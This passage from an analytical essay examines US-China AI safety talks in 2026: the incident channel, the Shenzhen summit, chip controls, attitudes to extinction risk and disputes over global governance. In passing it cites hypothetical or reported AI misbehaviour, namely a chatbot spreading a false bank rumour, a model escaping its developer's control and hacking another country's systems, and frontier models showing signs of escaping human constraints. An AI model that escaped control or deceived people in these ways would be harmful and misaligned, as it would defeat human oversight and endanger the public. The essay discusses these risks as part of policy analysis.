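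The missing definition of an "incident" matters more. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody knew which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Suppose an American chatbot invented a rumour about a failing bank, causing panic in several Chinese cities. A Chinese official might consider this a threat to national security and expect an American warning, while an American official might see it as a false statement for the company to correct.

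This is the clearest place in the Washington agreement where differing ideas of safety could cause trouble, but rivals have solved such a problem before. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could risk starting a nuclear war. They did not need a shared theory of security to agree on that. A list of AI incidents could begin with something equally specific, such as a model that escapes its developer's control and breaks into another country's computers.

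Sending a warning would still take some trust. A government that reported an escape would be admitting that one of its leading companies had lost control of a model, and its rival could use that to attack the model's weaknesses or embarrass the company. Each side might therefore wait until the other already knew. A rule setting a reporting deadline would be stronger evidence of cooperation than the channel itself.

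The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This fits the prediction that rivals will agree to talk and warn each other before they agree to limit anything.

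### What happened in November

On October 8, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the China-US AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, gave no date and referred the question to the responsible Chinese department (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*, 2026).

Bessent was more specific in a New York speech on November 10, saying that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported this plan. The planned exchange was the closest the two governments' discussions had come to a common standard, which would depend on rivals accepting each other's tests.

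On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded less hopeful. He told reporters that officials had held technical-level conversations but had nothing to announce, and that the subject was "still a work in progress", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). He added that each government would act in its own interest.

A week later, just before the Shenzhen summit, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

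Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. The account mentions no exchange of testing methods and no new mechanism.

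The next day, Bessent described a more definite result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account includes Xi's general call for human control but no agreement on military AI. By November 28, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

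BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account supports this, and BigGo is a news aggregator, so the claim deserves little weight.

It is therefore doubtful whether the promised November round took place. Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue or an exchange of testing practices. They may count the leaders' conversation, or the technical talks Rubio mentioned, as the "next exchange", a loose phrase that both September texts used. Officials may also have met privately. Publicly, the two governments have produced only another statement of principle, which is roughly what they achieved in Lima two years earlier.

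### Chips, and a pause that would suit only one side

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved when Trump and Xi parted, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

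On the day of the new restrictions, a reporter asked Mao about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Mao replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not divide it along ideological lines or form closed groups, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

American officials also had complaints. Before the Beijing summit, the White House issued a memorandum accusing foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to train their models on the answers of American models. Fudan University described the memorandum as part of continuing pressure in Washington for tighter controls, which also included a bill in the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

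Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen show how a shared fear can make rivalry worse. Bessent and Xi both regard AI as a security risk, but Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. If Chinese officials reason the same way about American models, agreement about the danger will lead both countries to develop AI faster.

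The two countries would also gain different things from slowing down. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, a pause would preserve an American lead, which gives China a reason to refuse unless it gets something in return. The United States would worry that China might use the pause to catch up. Each government could sincerely want safer models and still reject the other's terms.

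Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for worldwide pacing of AI development. Rivals should find slowing down the hardest thing to accept, so his call directly challenged the American and Chinese governments. Amodei also has an interest in the question, because a slower race might protect Anthropic's position as a maker of some of the leading models. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a limit proposed by an American company would keep American companies ahead.

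At the end of September, Beijing neither publicly accepted nor rejected pacing. Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesperson, said on September 28 that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States. Xinhua's report of his statement included nothing about slowing down. He presented the talks partly as a way to help AI develop for everyone's benefit, a goal compatible with safety rules but not obviously with a pause.

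After the Washington summit, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was also reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His concern that limits might endanger that lead is an almost open statement of rivalry.

### Which government is more worried about extinction?

By late 2026, the most prominent American and Chinese statements no longer fitted the usual contrast between a West worried about catastrophe and a China worried about political content. Trump had dismissed fears that AI could wipe out humanity. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself,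 could threaten human survival.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the *Qiushi* essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not bind any Chinese regulator or company, and the Party may have published it partly for foreign readers. But officials read *Qiushi* for the leadership's current thinking, so the essay is better evidence of a change in Beijing than a speech at an international conference would be. It is also consistent with the warnings in version 3.0 of TC260's framework.

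Trump's view partly overlaps with *Qiushi*'s. In Shenzhen, Trump said AI has harmful elements that need careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Many American researchers, company executives and state legislators take the risk of human extinction more seriously than he does. People disagree about how bad AI could be at least as much within each country as between the two.

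Gabriel Wagner, of Concordia AI, holds that the United States and China have more in common than people usually assume. Concordia AI promotes cooperation on AI safety, so it has some reason to emphasise common ground. However, other Americans and Chinese have reached similar conclusions. At a dialogue in October 2025, delegations from both countries agreed that AI poses systemic risks that no country can deal with alone, according to a consensus document from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), an American non-profit. In the same passage, they agreed that both countries see AI as a core source of future economic competitiveness. A government can hold both beliefs, and together they explain a good deal of its caution.

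Leaders' beliefs about the size of the danger can still affect whether an agreement is possible, and may matter more than the two countries' different definitions of safety. In the invented example, both governments gave a race a score of 2. If they came to believe that a race would probably end in disaster, they would lower that score to 0. With racing alone still worth 3, holding back would then be better whenever there was any chance that the other side would do the same. A president who is unworried about extinction has less reason to accept limits, whatever list of risks the negotiators agree on.

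### Washington's objection to any global rule

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had written after the September summit that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and had rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the United States had also asked the G20, a group of major economies, not to govern AI.

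This objection extends beyond China. The United States and Britain share most of their ideas about catastrophic risk and trust each other enough to have tested a Chinese model together in July, but they have no common licensing standard. American and European rules cover much the same dangers, yet the United States has not joined the EU in a binding standard. This suggests that differing ideas and distrust of a rival are not the whole problem, since neither should prevent an agreement between the United States and its closest allies.

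Xi's stated position is closer to a common standard than the Trump administration's. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he called for shared rules and technical standards for AI. But China wants the UN at the centre of such arrangements, and the Trump administration objects to global governance in any form. The two governments now disagree more openly about who should make the rules than about which disasters the rules should prevent.

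The American position could change faster than a rivalry between great powers. The new Democratic majorities in Congress may be more willing to pass a federal law on frontier models. However, a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and suspicion of China is common in both parties. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) lists shifting politics in Washington and the new chip restrictions among the main threats to the truce.

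Trump is also only partly to blame. Talks with China achieved little under Biden, who favoured safety rules, and the incident channel came from Trump's administration, which opposes most of them. An American president more sympathetic to such rules would remove only one of the obstacles.

### How much each explanation accounts for

For a standard that covers only catastrophic risk, rivalry probably accounts for about half the difficulty, American politics for about a third, and differing ideas of safety for the rest. These shares are a judgment, and they are slightly misleading because either rivalry or American politics could block an agreement on its own.

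Rivalry gets the most weight because it fits the most events. It explains why the Geneva talks produced complaints about misuse and restrictions, why the leaders agreed about nuclear weapons and hotlines, and why the exchange of testing methods has been slow to appear. It also explains why new chip controls arrived in the same week as friendly statements about cooperation. American politics better explains why Washington refuses binding rules even with allies.

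Differing ideas get the smallest share mainly because no public account of the talks describes a dispute over political content. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the governments negotiate in private, and diplomats may have kept to nuclear weapons, military decisions and serious incidents because they knew that discussing content would fail. Differences over the meaning of "incident" or "human control" could also emerge once officials write detailed rules. A standard that also covered content security would fail over differing ideas even without rivalry.

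Immature science is a separate obstacle. Even friendly governments with identical ideas of safety would struggle to license models when nobody has a reliable test for loss of control. This may partly explain why allies have no common standard, in which case American politics is less to blame.

Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 will be a useful test of this question, because the group includes both China and the United States. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain plans to use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before Britain takes over.

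The negotiations could show more clearly than the summits have what the main obstacle is. If China and the United States argue over whose control counts as human control, or over whether "beneficial use" includes social stability, their differing ideas of safety are a bigger obstacle than they have seemed so far. If both accept human oversight but resist independent checks on their own laboratories, that would be evidence of rivalry. If the United States refuses to sign even a weak text that its allies and China have accepted, the main obstacle would be in Washington.
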